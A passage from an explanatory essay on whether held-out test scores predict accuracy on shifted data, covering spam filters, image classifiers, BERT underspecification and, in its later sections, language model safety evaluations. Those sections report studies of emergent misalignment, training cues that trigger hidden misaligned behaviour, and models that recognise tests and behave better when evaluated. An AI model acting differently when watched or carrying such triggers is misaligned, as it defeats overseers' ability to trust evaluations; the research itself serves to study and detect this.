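With $m$ training messages, a bad classifier gets them all right by luck with probability about $2^{-0.7m}$, so about one of the first $2^{0.7m}$ bad classifiers will fit the data perfectly. The prior falls slowly along the list, so this classifier has a prior probability of roughly $2^{-0.7m}$. The good classifier has a much higher prior probability, but it gets a fifth of the training labels wrong, so the labels have a probability of only about $2^{-0.72m}$ under it. The lucky classifier therefore ends up more probable. More data doesn't help, because the lucky classifier's advantage grows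 with $m$.

When the best classifier has an error of 20%, the error can be close to 36% for a learner that picks the most probable classifier and about 25.9% for the Bayesian vote. A different learner, which minimises a bound based on training error and prior probability, finds the best classifier as data accumulate. The problem therefore comes from the assumption about mistakes, which Grünwald and Langford describe as standard in machine learning.

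According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), a later study found the same problem in Bayesian regression on some real datasets. One proposed remedy raises the probability of the data under each model to a power below 1, so that a lucky fit counts for less.

The company would notice this failure if it used a held-out set, because a classifier that was perfect on the training data would misclassify roughly 35% of fresh March messages.

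### Corrupted images

A held-out set can miss a failure caused by features that never vary in the available data. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compares Bayesian averages with single networks trained in the usual way, by SGD with a penalty on large weights. The paper approximates the Bayesian average with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from the posterior accurately but requires a lot of computation.

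On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the Bayesian average beat the single network's accuracy by more than five percentage points. On the most heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time and the single network 69%. A company choosing between them by held-out score would have picked the Bayesian average, which did much worse on the pixelated images.

In MNIST, for example, some pixels near the edge are black in every image. A black pixel has the value zero, so multiplying it by any first-layer weight gives zero. The training data therefore contain no information about that weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each sampled network has a random value for the weight, while the single network has a value close to zero because the penalty shrinks any weight that doesn't help to fit the data.

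Suppose 100 such pixels each have a weight drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1. If a corruption turns them all white, with value 1, they add a random number with standard deviation $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$ to the input of a unit in the network. Averaging over many networks doesn't remove the effect, because each network transforms this input nonlinearly before the predictions are averaged. In models that are linear in their weights, the Bayesian average and the single best fit make the same predictions, so the problem usually doesn't arise.

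Izmailov and colleagues prove a more general result for any fixed linear relation between the inputs. If two pixels are always equal in training, for example, the data don't determine how the network responds to a difference between them. To test this, they added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The noise hardly affected the single network but made the Bayesian average much less accurate. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

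Their remedy is a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. It improved accuracy on most corruptions and made the Bayesian average competitive with an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. But the average still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

This prior assumes that whatever didn't vary in training doesn't matter. That is reasonable at the edges of digit images, where a white pixel doesn't turn a 3 into an 8. But with this prior, the spam filter would ignore Thai characters, since none appeared in March, and those are the features that separate Thai spam from other Thai mail. Izmailov and colleagues improved the prior for a particular kind of corruption, using knowledge about images that wasn't in the training labels.

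### Which results apply to a trained network

The dead pixels also limit what the comparisons between SGD and posterior sampling can show. Without the penalty on large weights, SGD leaves the weights for those pixels at their random starting values, much as a Gibbs learner would. With the penalty, SGD moves them towards zero. A network trained with the penalty and one trained without it could give identical labels to every ordinary MNIST image and still disagree when the edges are white. Mingard and colleagues told functions apart by their labels on 100 images from the same dataset as the training images, so the close match they found between SGD and posterior sampling is evidence only about inputs from $P$.

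The bounds on the Gibbs learner's error on inputs from $P$ apply to networks actually sampled from the posterior. They apply to networks trained with SGD only to the extent that those networks resemble posterior samples, and the experiments with random labels and small training sets show that this resemblance can fail. A company seldom needs the bounds for a finished network, because it can run a held-out test instead.

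The theorem that more data cannot raise the expected error on a fixed input doesn't apply to trained networks, because it requires the target to come from the learner's prior. The comparisons with SGD test only whether a network behaves as its own prior and data would predict, not whether the prior meets this requirement. The prior could still be wrong, so $r(x)$ is not a reliable error rate for Thai mail. Even if a company could sample perfectly from its network's posterior, the figure would depend on how it had chosen to draw the random weights.

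## How well has held-out accuracy predicted accuracy on shifted data?

A company without a reliable prior can still look at how other models performed when their inputs changed. Several research groups have tested many models on two labelled datasets, a held-out set from the test distribution $P$ and a second set from a new distribution $Q$. For many pairs of datasets, a model's accuracy on the first predicted its accuracy on the second to within a few percentage points. For other pairs, models with the same held-out accuracy ranged from very good to worse than guessing on the second.

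### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers from a decade of research on 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. They took the new images from the same sources the datasets' original creators had used and followed the same labelling instructions.

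Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The 95% interval for its original accuracy was 82.5% to 83.2%, but such an interval applies only to images from the original distribution.

Chance can't explain such drops, since it would move a score on 10,000 images by about one point at most. The drops also don't seem to come from developers' years of tuning models to the old test sets, because later models would then have dropped more than earlier ones, and they dropped less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could reproduce the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images.

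If that is right, the distribution of labelled images shifted by at least 0.107 in total variation distance, even though the researchers were trying to keep it the same. The total variation bound rules out a 10.7-point drop in a model's accuracy from any smaller shift.

The ranking of the models barely changed. The model that came first on the old CIFAR-10 test also came first on the new one, though its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. AlexNet, an influential early network, ranked 64th on both ImageNet tests, with 56.5% accuracy on the old one and 44.0% on the new one. So the old scores were a good guide for choosing the best available classifier, but not for judging whether it would reach 80% accuracy on ImageNet photographs. Several models reached that on the old test, and none came close on the new one.

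Models can keep the same ranking when their accuracy drops, partly because they make errors on similar inputs. If a better model is right on every input that a worse model gets right, it will be at least as accurate on any mix of inputs, however low both scores fall.

### A line through thousands of models

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues could predict the new accuracy from the old one with a straight line:

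$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7\%.$$

This cannot hold for weak models. A model with an old accuracy of 43% would have a new accuracy of zero, when guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, got a closer fit over a wider range by first transforming both accuracies. The probit of an accuracy $a$, written $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $a$ of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. If $a_P$ and $a_Q$ are a model's accuracies on the two distributions, the fitted relation is

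$$\Phi^{-1}(a_Q) = s\,\Phi^{-1}(a_P) + b.$$

For the new CIFAR-10 test, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the probit line a slope $s$ of 0.842 and an intercept $b$ of −0.216. A model with 95% accuracy on the old test has a probit of 1.645, which the line maps to 1.169, or 87.9% accuracy on the new test. The straight line predicts almost the same accuracy. But for a model with 60% on the old test, the probit line predicts 50% and the straight line 29%.

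Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. The table gives some of their results. $R^2$ is the share of variation in the transformed new accuracies that the line accounts for.

| Original data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New test set by Recht and colleagues | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
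| ImageNet | New test set by Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

When Miller and colleagues changed a model's size, training time or amount of training data, its accuracies on held-out and shifted data changed together and almost always stayed on the same line. Training first on other data sometimes produced a different line, as with the wildlife camera images.

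Their paper also gives a simple case in which a line must appear. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the inputs in each follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The classes are centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A rule that computes a weighted sum of the features and checks its sign, with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1, has accuracy $\Phi(\theta \cdot \mu/\sigma)$. Its probit is therefore $\theta \cdot \mu/\sigma$. Now suppose the shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, adds a step of length $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies $\sigma$ by $\gamma$. The new probit is

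$$\frac{\theta \cdot (\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta)}{\gamma\sigma} = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_P) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta \cdot \Delta.$$

With $d$ features, $\theta \cdot \Delta$ typically has magnitude about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.01 for 10,000 features, so all such rules fall close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. This holds only if $\Delta$ is independent of the rule. An adversary who knows $\theta$ can choose $\Delta$ so that $\theta \cdot \Delta = -1$, which is a hundred times larger in magnitude.

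The calculation also suggests why held-out and shifted accuracy are not linearly related under some shifts. If the shift adds more spread in some directions than in others, relative to the original data, then two equally accurate rules can lose different amounts of accuracy because they rely on different features. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. $R^2$ was only 0.44 when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, but 0.93 when it had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

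The clearest failure of prediction was on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Models classify whether an image contains tumour tissue, and the new images come from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with a held-out accuracy of about 95%, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

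### Estimating the line without labels

A developer would normally need labels from $Q$ to fit the line, but Baek and colleagues found that unlabelled data is often enough. They measured agreement, the share of inputs to which two models give the same answer. When accuracies on two distributions fell on a line, the agreements between pairs of neural networks also fell on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

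A company with several filters could use this to estimate each filter's accuracy on its April mail. It measures how often each pair of filters agrees on the March held-out set and on unlabelled April messages, then fits a line to the probits of those rates. It uses that line to convert a filter's March accuracy into an estimate for April. A more elaborate version also uses the filter's agreement with the others, and needs at least three filters.

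The table shows how well this version worked. The last two columns give the average absolute error, in percentage points, of the estimates from the agreement method and from its strongest rival in most of the tests, a method that uses the model's confidence in its answers.

| New data | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement | Error, agreement method | Error, confidence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
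| CIFAR-10, new test set | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, another new set | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet, new test set | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The developer can see from the unlabelled data that the agreements for Camelyon17 don't form a line, which is a reason to distrust the estimate. But the slope can be wrong even when the fit is good. In the second row, both lines fit almost perfectly, yet for a model with 95% held-out accuracy, the accuracy line gives 83.6% accuracy on the new data and the agreement line gives 87.6%.

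Baek and colleagues found that the lines for agreement and accuracy matched only among neural networks, and they knew of no reason to expect the match. It depends on the models making sufficiently different mistakes, since shared mistakes don't show up as disagreement.

This matters for foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Versions adapted from one model start out almost identical, so they may make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways to make them differ: starting the last layer from different random weights, changing the order of the training data, and training on different subsets. Only random last layers reliably produced matching lines. With the image model CLIP, the predicted accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was off by an average of 15% of the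 true accuracy with random last layers, and by 36% to 37% with the other two methods.

The researchers also adapted several language models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Despite their different training data, the models all fell on one line when tested on passages from other sources. For Reddit passages, the agreement method had an average error of 3.6%, compared with 9.2% for the next best type of method. These results exclude shifts where the agreements fitted a line poorly. The method was also unreliable for foundation models used without adaptation, which is how many people now use language models.

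### The same score from different rules

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned it 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each run used the same training set, a large collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples.

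On 9,815 held-out pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The 95% interval for each score is about ±0.7 points, so the scores barely distinguish the models. Any two models typically gave the same answer on 93% of the pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, which is designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This works for many ordinary sentence pairs, but "The lawyer visited the doctor" doesn't follow from "The doctor visited the lawyer". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, the models' accuracies ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would have given 50%. On another group of sentences, accuracies ranged from 4% to 76%.

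The held-out test could not reveal this because many different models fit the held-out data equally well. Let $S$ be the set of models that the training procedure could produce and that have about the same held-out error. Knowing only that a model $h$ belongs to $S$, the best one can do is

$$\min_{g \in S} e_Q(g) \;\le\; e_Q(h) \;\le\; \max_{g \in S} e_Q(g).$$

For the swapped sentences, the 100 runs alone show that the lower limit is at most 34% and the upper limit is 100%. By the equal-likelihood argument, a larger held-out set would not remove from $S$ models that differ only on $Q$. Details of the training procedure, such as the random starting weights, determine which of these models the developer gets.

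McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many equally attractive points, and that small random differences determine which one it reaches. The models' weights provide some evidence for this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the BERT models that used sentence structure and those that used the shortcut lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

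Choosing the run with the best held-out score may not help much either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of fine-tuning the standard-size BERT to recognise paraphrases. The top 15% of runs on one held-out set were only 0.09% better than average on a second held-out set from the same source.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similar held-out performance. They distinguish this from a conflict between held-out accuracy and the behaviour a developer wants. In one study they cite, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the held-out images, so a model that ignored it would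 have scored lower. Retraining would tend to reproduce that fault, whereas retraining with an underspecified procedure can give either a good model or a bad one, because both may score equally well.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both a disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ days and one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ days. Early case counts can't distinguish the two, but in the standard model about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5% at the peak of the second. Knowing how long patients stay infectious would show which forecast to use.

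They found the same problem in real genetic data. They built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye from a database of British volunteers. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different representative from each group of variants. The models did about equally well on held-out British participants but varied much more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so the British test was almost useless for choosing a model to use on the other participants.

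D'Amour and colleagues also report evidence of underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They recommend testing directly for the behaviour an application requires. Retraining a model with several random seeds and comparing the results on such tests is a practical way to find which behaviours the training procedure does not determine, but it can miss problems because a few runs show only part of $S$.

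BERT's results differ from the straight lines largely because of the shift. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* also adapted language models to MNLI, and their accuracies followed a line when the new data were SNLI, another general collection of sentence pairs. HANS differs because its sentences were chosen to make a common shortcut fail. A line on one shift is therefore weak evidence that accuracies will follow a line on another, even when the task and training data are the same.

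### When a higher held-out score goes with worse results

With underspecification, the held-out score carries little information about accuracy on $Q$, and sometimes a higher score goes with lower accuracy on $Q$. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, tested this on the Camelyon17 tissue images. They took ten networks that differed in their random seeds and retrained the last layer of each, with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, the retrained classifiers with higher held-out accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital.

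The held-out accuracies in each group were so close together that the pattern was visible only on careful inspection. Teney and colleagues made it clearer by training classifiers in sets of 24, with a penalty when classifiers in the same set relied on the same features. As held-out accuracy increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose, then fell. A developer who chose the classifier with the highest held-out accuracy would have missed the one that was most accurate at the new hospital.

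Earlier comparisons could easily have missed this inverse relation, which disappeared when Teney and colleagues put all ten groups on one plot and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes. The remaining points formed a vertical strip, with similar held-out accuracies but widely varying accuracies at the new hospital. The team also found inverse relations, to different extents, on four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, where the background of a picture usually indicates whether the bird is a land bird or a water bird. Relying on the background raises a model's accuracy while this pattern holds and lowers it when the backgrounds change.

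Mistakes in the labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can together make the correlation negative. It also proves a lower bound on the shifted error for linear classifiers, under certain conditions on the noise and the irrelevant features. Suppose some March messages have the wrong label, and a filter fits them all by giving small weights to irrelevant details that vary little that month. The held-out score barely drops. But if those details vary much more in April, they can affect the filter's output more than the useful details do and cause errors.

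Held-out accuracy still has some use despite these inverse relations. The large study by Miller and colleagues found strong positive relations on most of the shifts it examined, and many of Teney and colleagues' clearest examples of inverse relations came from models trained to be unusually diverse. But Teney and colleagues' results do undermine the assumption that a higher held-out score always comes with at least some improvement on shifted data.

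### Recent language and multimodal models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and language models that are now several years old. Shifts are also harder to define for recent models, because their training data may include much of the public web. The 47 public language models that Xiao and Cheng tested ranked almost identically on original and paraphrased questions, which suggests that rankings can be stable under small changes in wording.

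Larger shifts still cause large drops. *OODBench* (2026) tests models that take both images and text, using ordinary and shifted data on which guessing would score 50%. One open model scored 81.4% on the ordinary data and 62.7% and 59.0% on two shifted sets. Another scored slightly higher on the ordinary data (83.4%) but lower on the same shifted sets (61.1% and 53.0%), and its lowest score was close to chance. Two models are too few to establish an inverse relation, but they show that a small lead on ordinary data can disappear after a shift.

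The text that detectors of AI-written text must classify changes whenever a new language model appears. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) trained detectors on text from one language model and tested them on text from another. The detectors caught more of the new text when the two models' writing was harder to tell apart. The correlation was 0.755, which leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained. Developers can measure this similarity before testing a detector on the new text, so it can help them judge where a held-out result is most likely to carry over.

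Agreement between models may become harder to interpret as they grow more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared models' judgements of texts with those of human readers. On its measure of agreement, pairs of models from 2024 scored 0.056 and pairs from 2026 scored 0.178. Agreement with readers rose at a similar rate, so part of the increase may reflect better judgement. But the newer models agreed with each other far more than with readers. The study didn't test whether this makes estimates of accuracy less reliable. If models share more of their mistakes on new data than on old, agreement will overstate their accuracy on the new data.

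### Using a fitted line

A fitted line describes the models and shifts that researchers tested. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for certain shifts, such as the one from the old CIFAR-10 test set to the new one, a fixed curve predicts the new accuracy to within one percentage point for every model trained in the usual way on the original data. They say that their experiments support this but don't prove it.

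Some models do not fall on the line. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 95% accuracy on the old test and 87.9% on the new one would drop to 52.5% and about 49% if half its answers, chosen at random, were replaced with random guesses. The line predicts 43.5% on the new test for that old-test accuracy, so the altered classifier is more than five points above it. Nobody would use such a classifier, but it shows that the line depends on how people usually build models. Results on Camelyon17 show that useful models can also be far from any common line.

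The number of shifts tested also limits the conclusion. Researchers found no line in several of the shifts they tried. Even if they had found one in all of ten randomly drawn shifts, the formula for testing offices shows that up to 26% of shifts could still lack one, at 95% confidence.

A company could reasonably use a line to decide which filters to try first on April's mail, or to estimate how much accuracy it will lose. This is more reasonable if the change resembles shifts on which the line has held before. To put a limit on the error, the company would also have to assume a limit on how far any model can fall from the line, which it can't get from the held-out score. The 100 BERT models had almost the same held-out score, so any line would have predicted almost the same accuracy for all of them on the swapped sentences, but their actual accuracies differed by up to 66 points.

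## What do evaluations of language models show about behaviour in use?

The BERT evaluations scored answers to fixed questions as right or wrong. Developers now also test how a language model behaves, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests, answers honestly and stays within its instructions. Here $P$ is the distribution of prompts that evaluators write or select, and $Q$ is the distribution of prompts that people send the model in use. A test prompt may be one paragraph whose answer has no real consequences, while a customer may let the model work for hours with access to a company's files.

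According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, companies and governments base major release decisions partly on evaluations of language models. But these evaluations miss risks that arise in new domains and tasks, because test conditions differ from real use to varying degrees.

### Forecasting rare failures

Even if $P$ and $Q$ were the same, a test would contain far fewer prompts than the model receives in use. If a model completes 1,000 test prompts without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.3%, which would still allow up to three million failures in a billion queries.

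In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a response to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 would usually count as a pass, but its elicitation probability is 0.001.

Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, the method assumes that

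$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, in which the highest values of a large random sample tend, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape for the score $-\ln(-\ln p)$. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

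Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. As $n$ grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula applies the same reduction to each further tenfold increase, so the exponent falls to 2.67 at $n = 10{,}000$ and 1.78 at $n = 100{,}000$. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, although only one prompt in the test exceeded 0.01%.

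A rare failure becomes likely over enough queries. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

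In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study shifts in distribution, and that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. The forecasts also assume a straight line. If one query in 10,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of them. In that case the phrase does not affect the ten highest scores, and the forecast is the same as for a model without this fault.

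### Narrow training with wide effects

Researchers have produced models with faults of this kind by accident. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't warn the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't give such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

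*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding examples in its training data. The 20% comes from eight questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers selected those eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, and that the rate on 48 preregistered questions was 6%. The same training therefore gave a failure rate of 6%, 20% or 65%, depending on who chose the prompts and how.

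Dubiński and colleagues then looked for models that answer the standard questions acceptably but give misaligned answers when a prompt contains a cue from the training data. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned. In other experiments the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code, or a remark that the answer was for teaching.

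| Training data | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41% |

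The last row shows that further training on good examples can remove most of the fault, though not all of it.

A standard test of a language model collects 100 answers to each of eight questions. If all 800 answers are fine, the failure rate on those eight questions is probably below 0.4%. But the test still covers only eight questions, just as 100 copies of one mass mailing test a spam filter on only one email. Even if the eight were a random sample of everything users ask, the model could still fail on up to 31% of questions, at 95% confidence.

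A random sample of prompts from use could reveal failures that more answers to the eight standard questions never would. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for Python formatting and the model in the first row fails on 22.3% of those. Its overall failure rate is then about 0.02%, and 10,000 randomly drawn prompts would have an 89% chance of revealing at least one failure.

Evaluators could add the cue to their test if they knew what it was, but cues can be hard to guess. One experiment trained models on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Every training prompt included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Such an instruction is meant to account for the odd answers, so that the model does not repeat them without it. Most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when the instruction was absent, and nearly always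 did when it was present. Some also claimed to be Hitler when instructed never to adopt an unexpected character.

#### Replications and explanations

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and on insecure code and compared the two versions of each on 240 new prompts. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were reliably worse after insecure code in both training runs. Three others were worse in only one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure code in all four models tested, which include GPT-4o and two large Qwen models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions, which is another reason not to rely on just eight questions.

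Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, and they present stopping training early as a practical remedy. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early prevented it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. But Qwen3-235B, one of the two models that reliably became misaligned, scored well on neutral prompts after early stopping and still behaved much like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts.

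The leading explanation is that the training strengthens a character already represented in the model. Researchers at OpenAI looked for features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes one that responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially activating this "toxic persona" feature pushed the original model towards misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned, and adjusting such features in misaligned models returned their rate of misaligned answers to nearly normal.

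If this is right, flawed code and praise for Nazis are closely linked in the model, although to an evaluator they look unrelated. Dubiński and colleagues add that training can tie the character to a cue, so that the model's character changes when the cue is present.

### Tests that a model can recognise

The cue could also be the test itself, so that a model behaves well when a prompt looks like a test and badly otherwise. Test prompts would then differ from prompts in use in the one respect that determines the model's behaviour. As with the spam filters that differ only on Thai mail, no number of test prompts could distinguish this model from one that always behaves well.

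In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 can tell evaluations from real use. They gave transcripts of its work to separate copies of the model and asked them whether each transcript came from an evaluation or from real use. The evaluations included public coding and mathematics benchmarks, private ones, and tests for scheming that Apollo Research and OpenAI had introduced in 2025. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The main clue was usually format, such as an exam-style question.

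The copies label a transcript as an evaluation with probability at least 0.989 in the tests and about 0.054 in use, so the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is at least about 0.935. The same model produced the answers in both settings, so the difference must come from the surrounding prompts and tools. For a model with no failures in these tests, the total variation bound therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 93.5% in use.

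Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real use and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 98.9% of tests, evaluators will see about one failure in 9,000 tests. In use, it will fail about once in 106 conversations, rather than once in 100, because it also misclassifies some real conversations as tests.

A model's ability to recognise a test makes the test misleading only if it changes the model's behaviour. A model might detect that a question looks like a test and still answer as it otherwise would. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, mentioning it in the written reasoning and acting on it.

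Some evidence suggests that models act differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In the alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real use. Williams and colleagues also found that such reasoning seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in these tests than in replayed conversations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention that it was in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it, so the ordinary test had made it look better than it was.

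Other models rarely mention being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six open models, with 3,000 answers from each to prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and at most 0.2% stated it explicitly. The share of answers that show awareness is only a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, since it can do so without mentioning it. The Beam model's developers look for unrealistic tests by comparing stated awareness in tests and in real traffic, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a lack of stated awareness is no evidence that a model is unaware.

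The problem may grow with training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that one line of models reasoned about the evaluation more often as training went on. This reasoning also made it harder to identify the reasons for the models' final choices.

### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can avoid much of this by drawing their prompts from real use. Williams and colleagues take conversations between users and an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use these rates to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in use, and can check the forecasts after its release.

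The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. Replayed conversations are much harder for the model to distinguish from real ones, and all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. The table gives some forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
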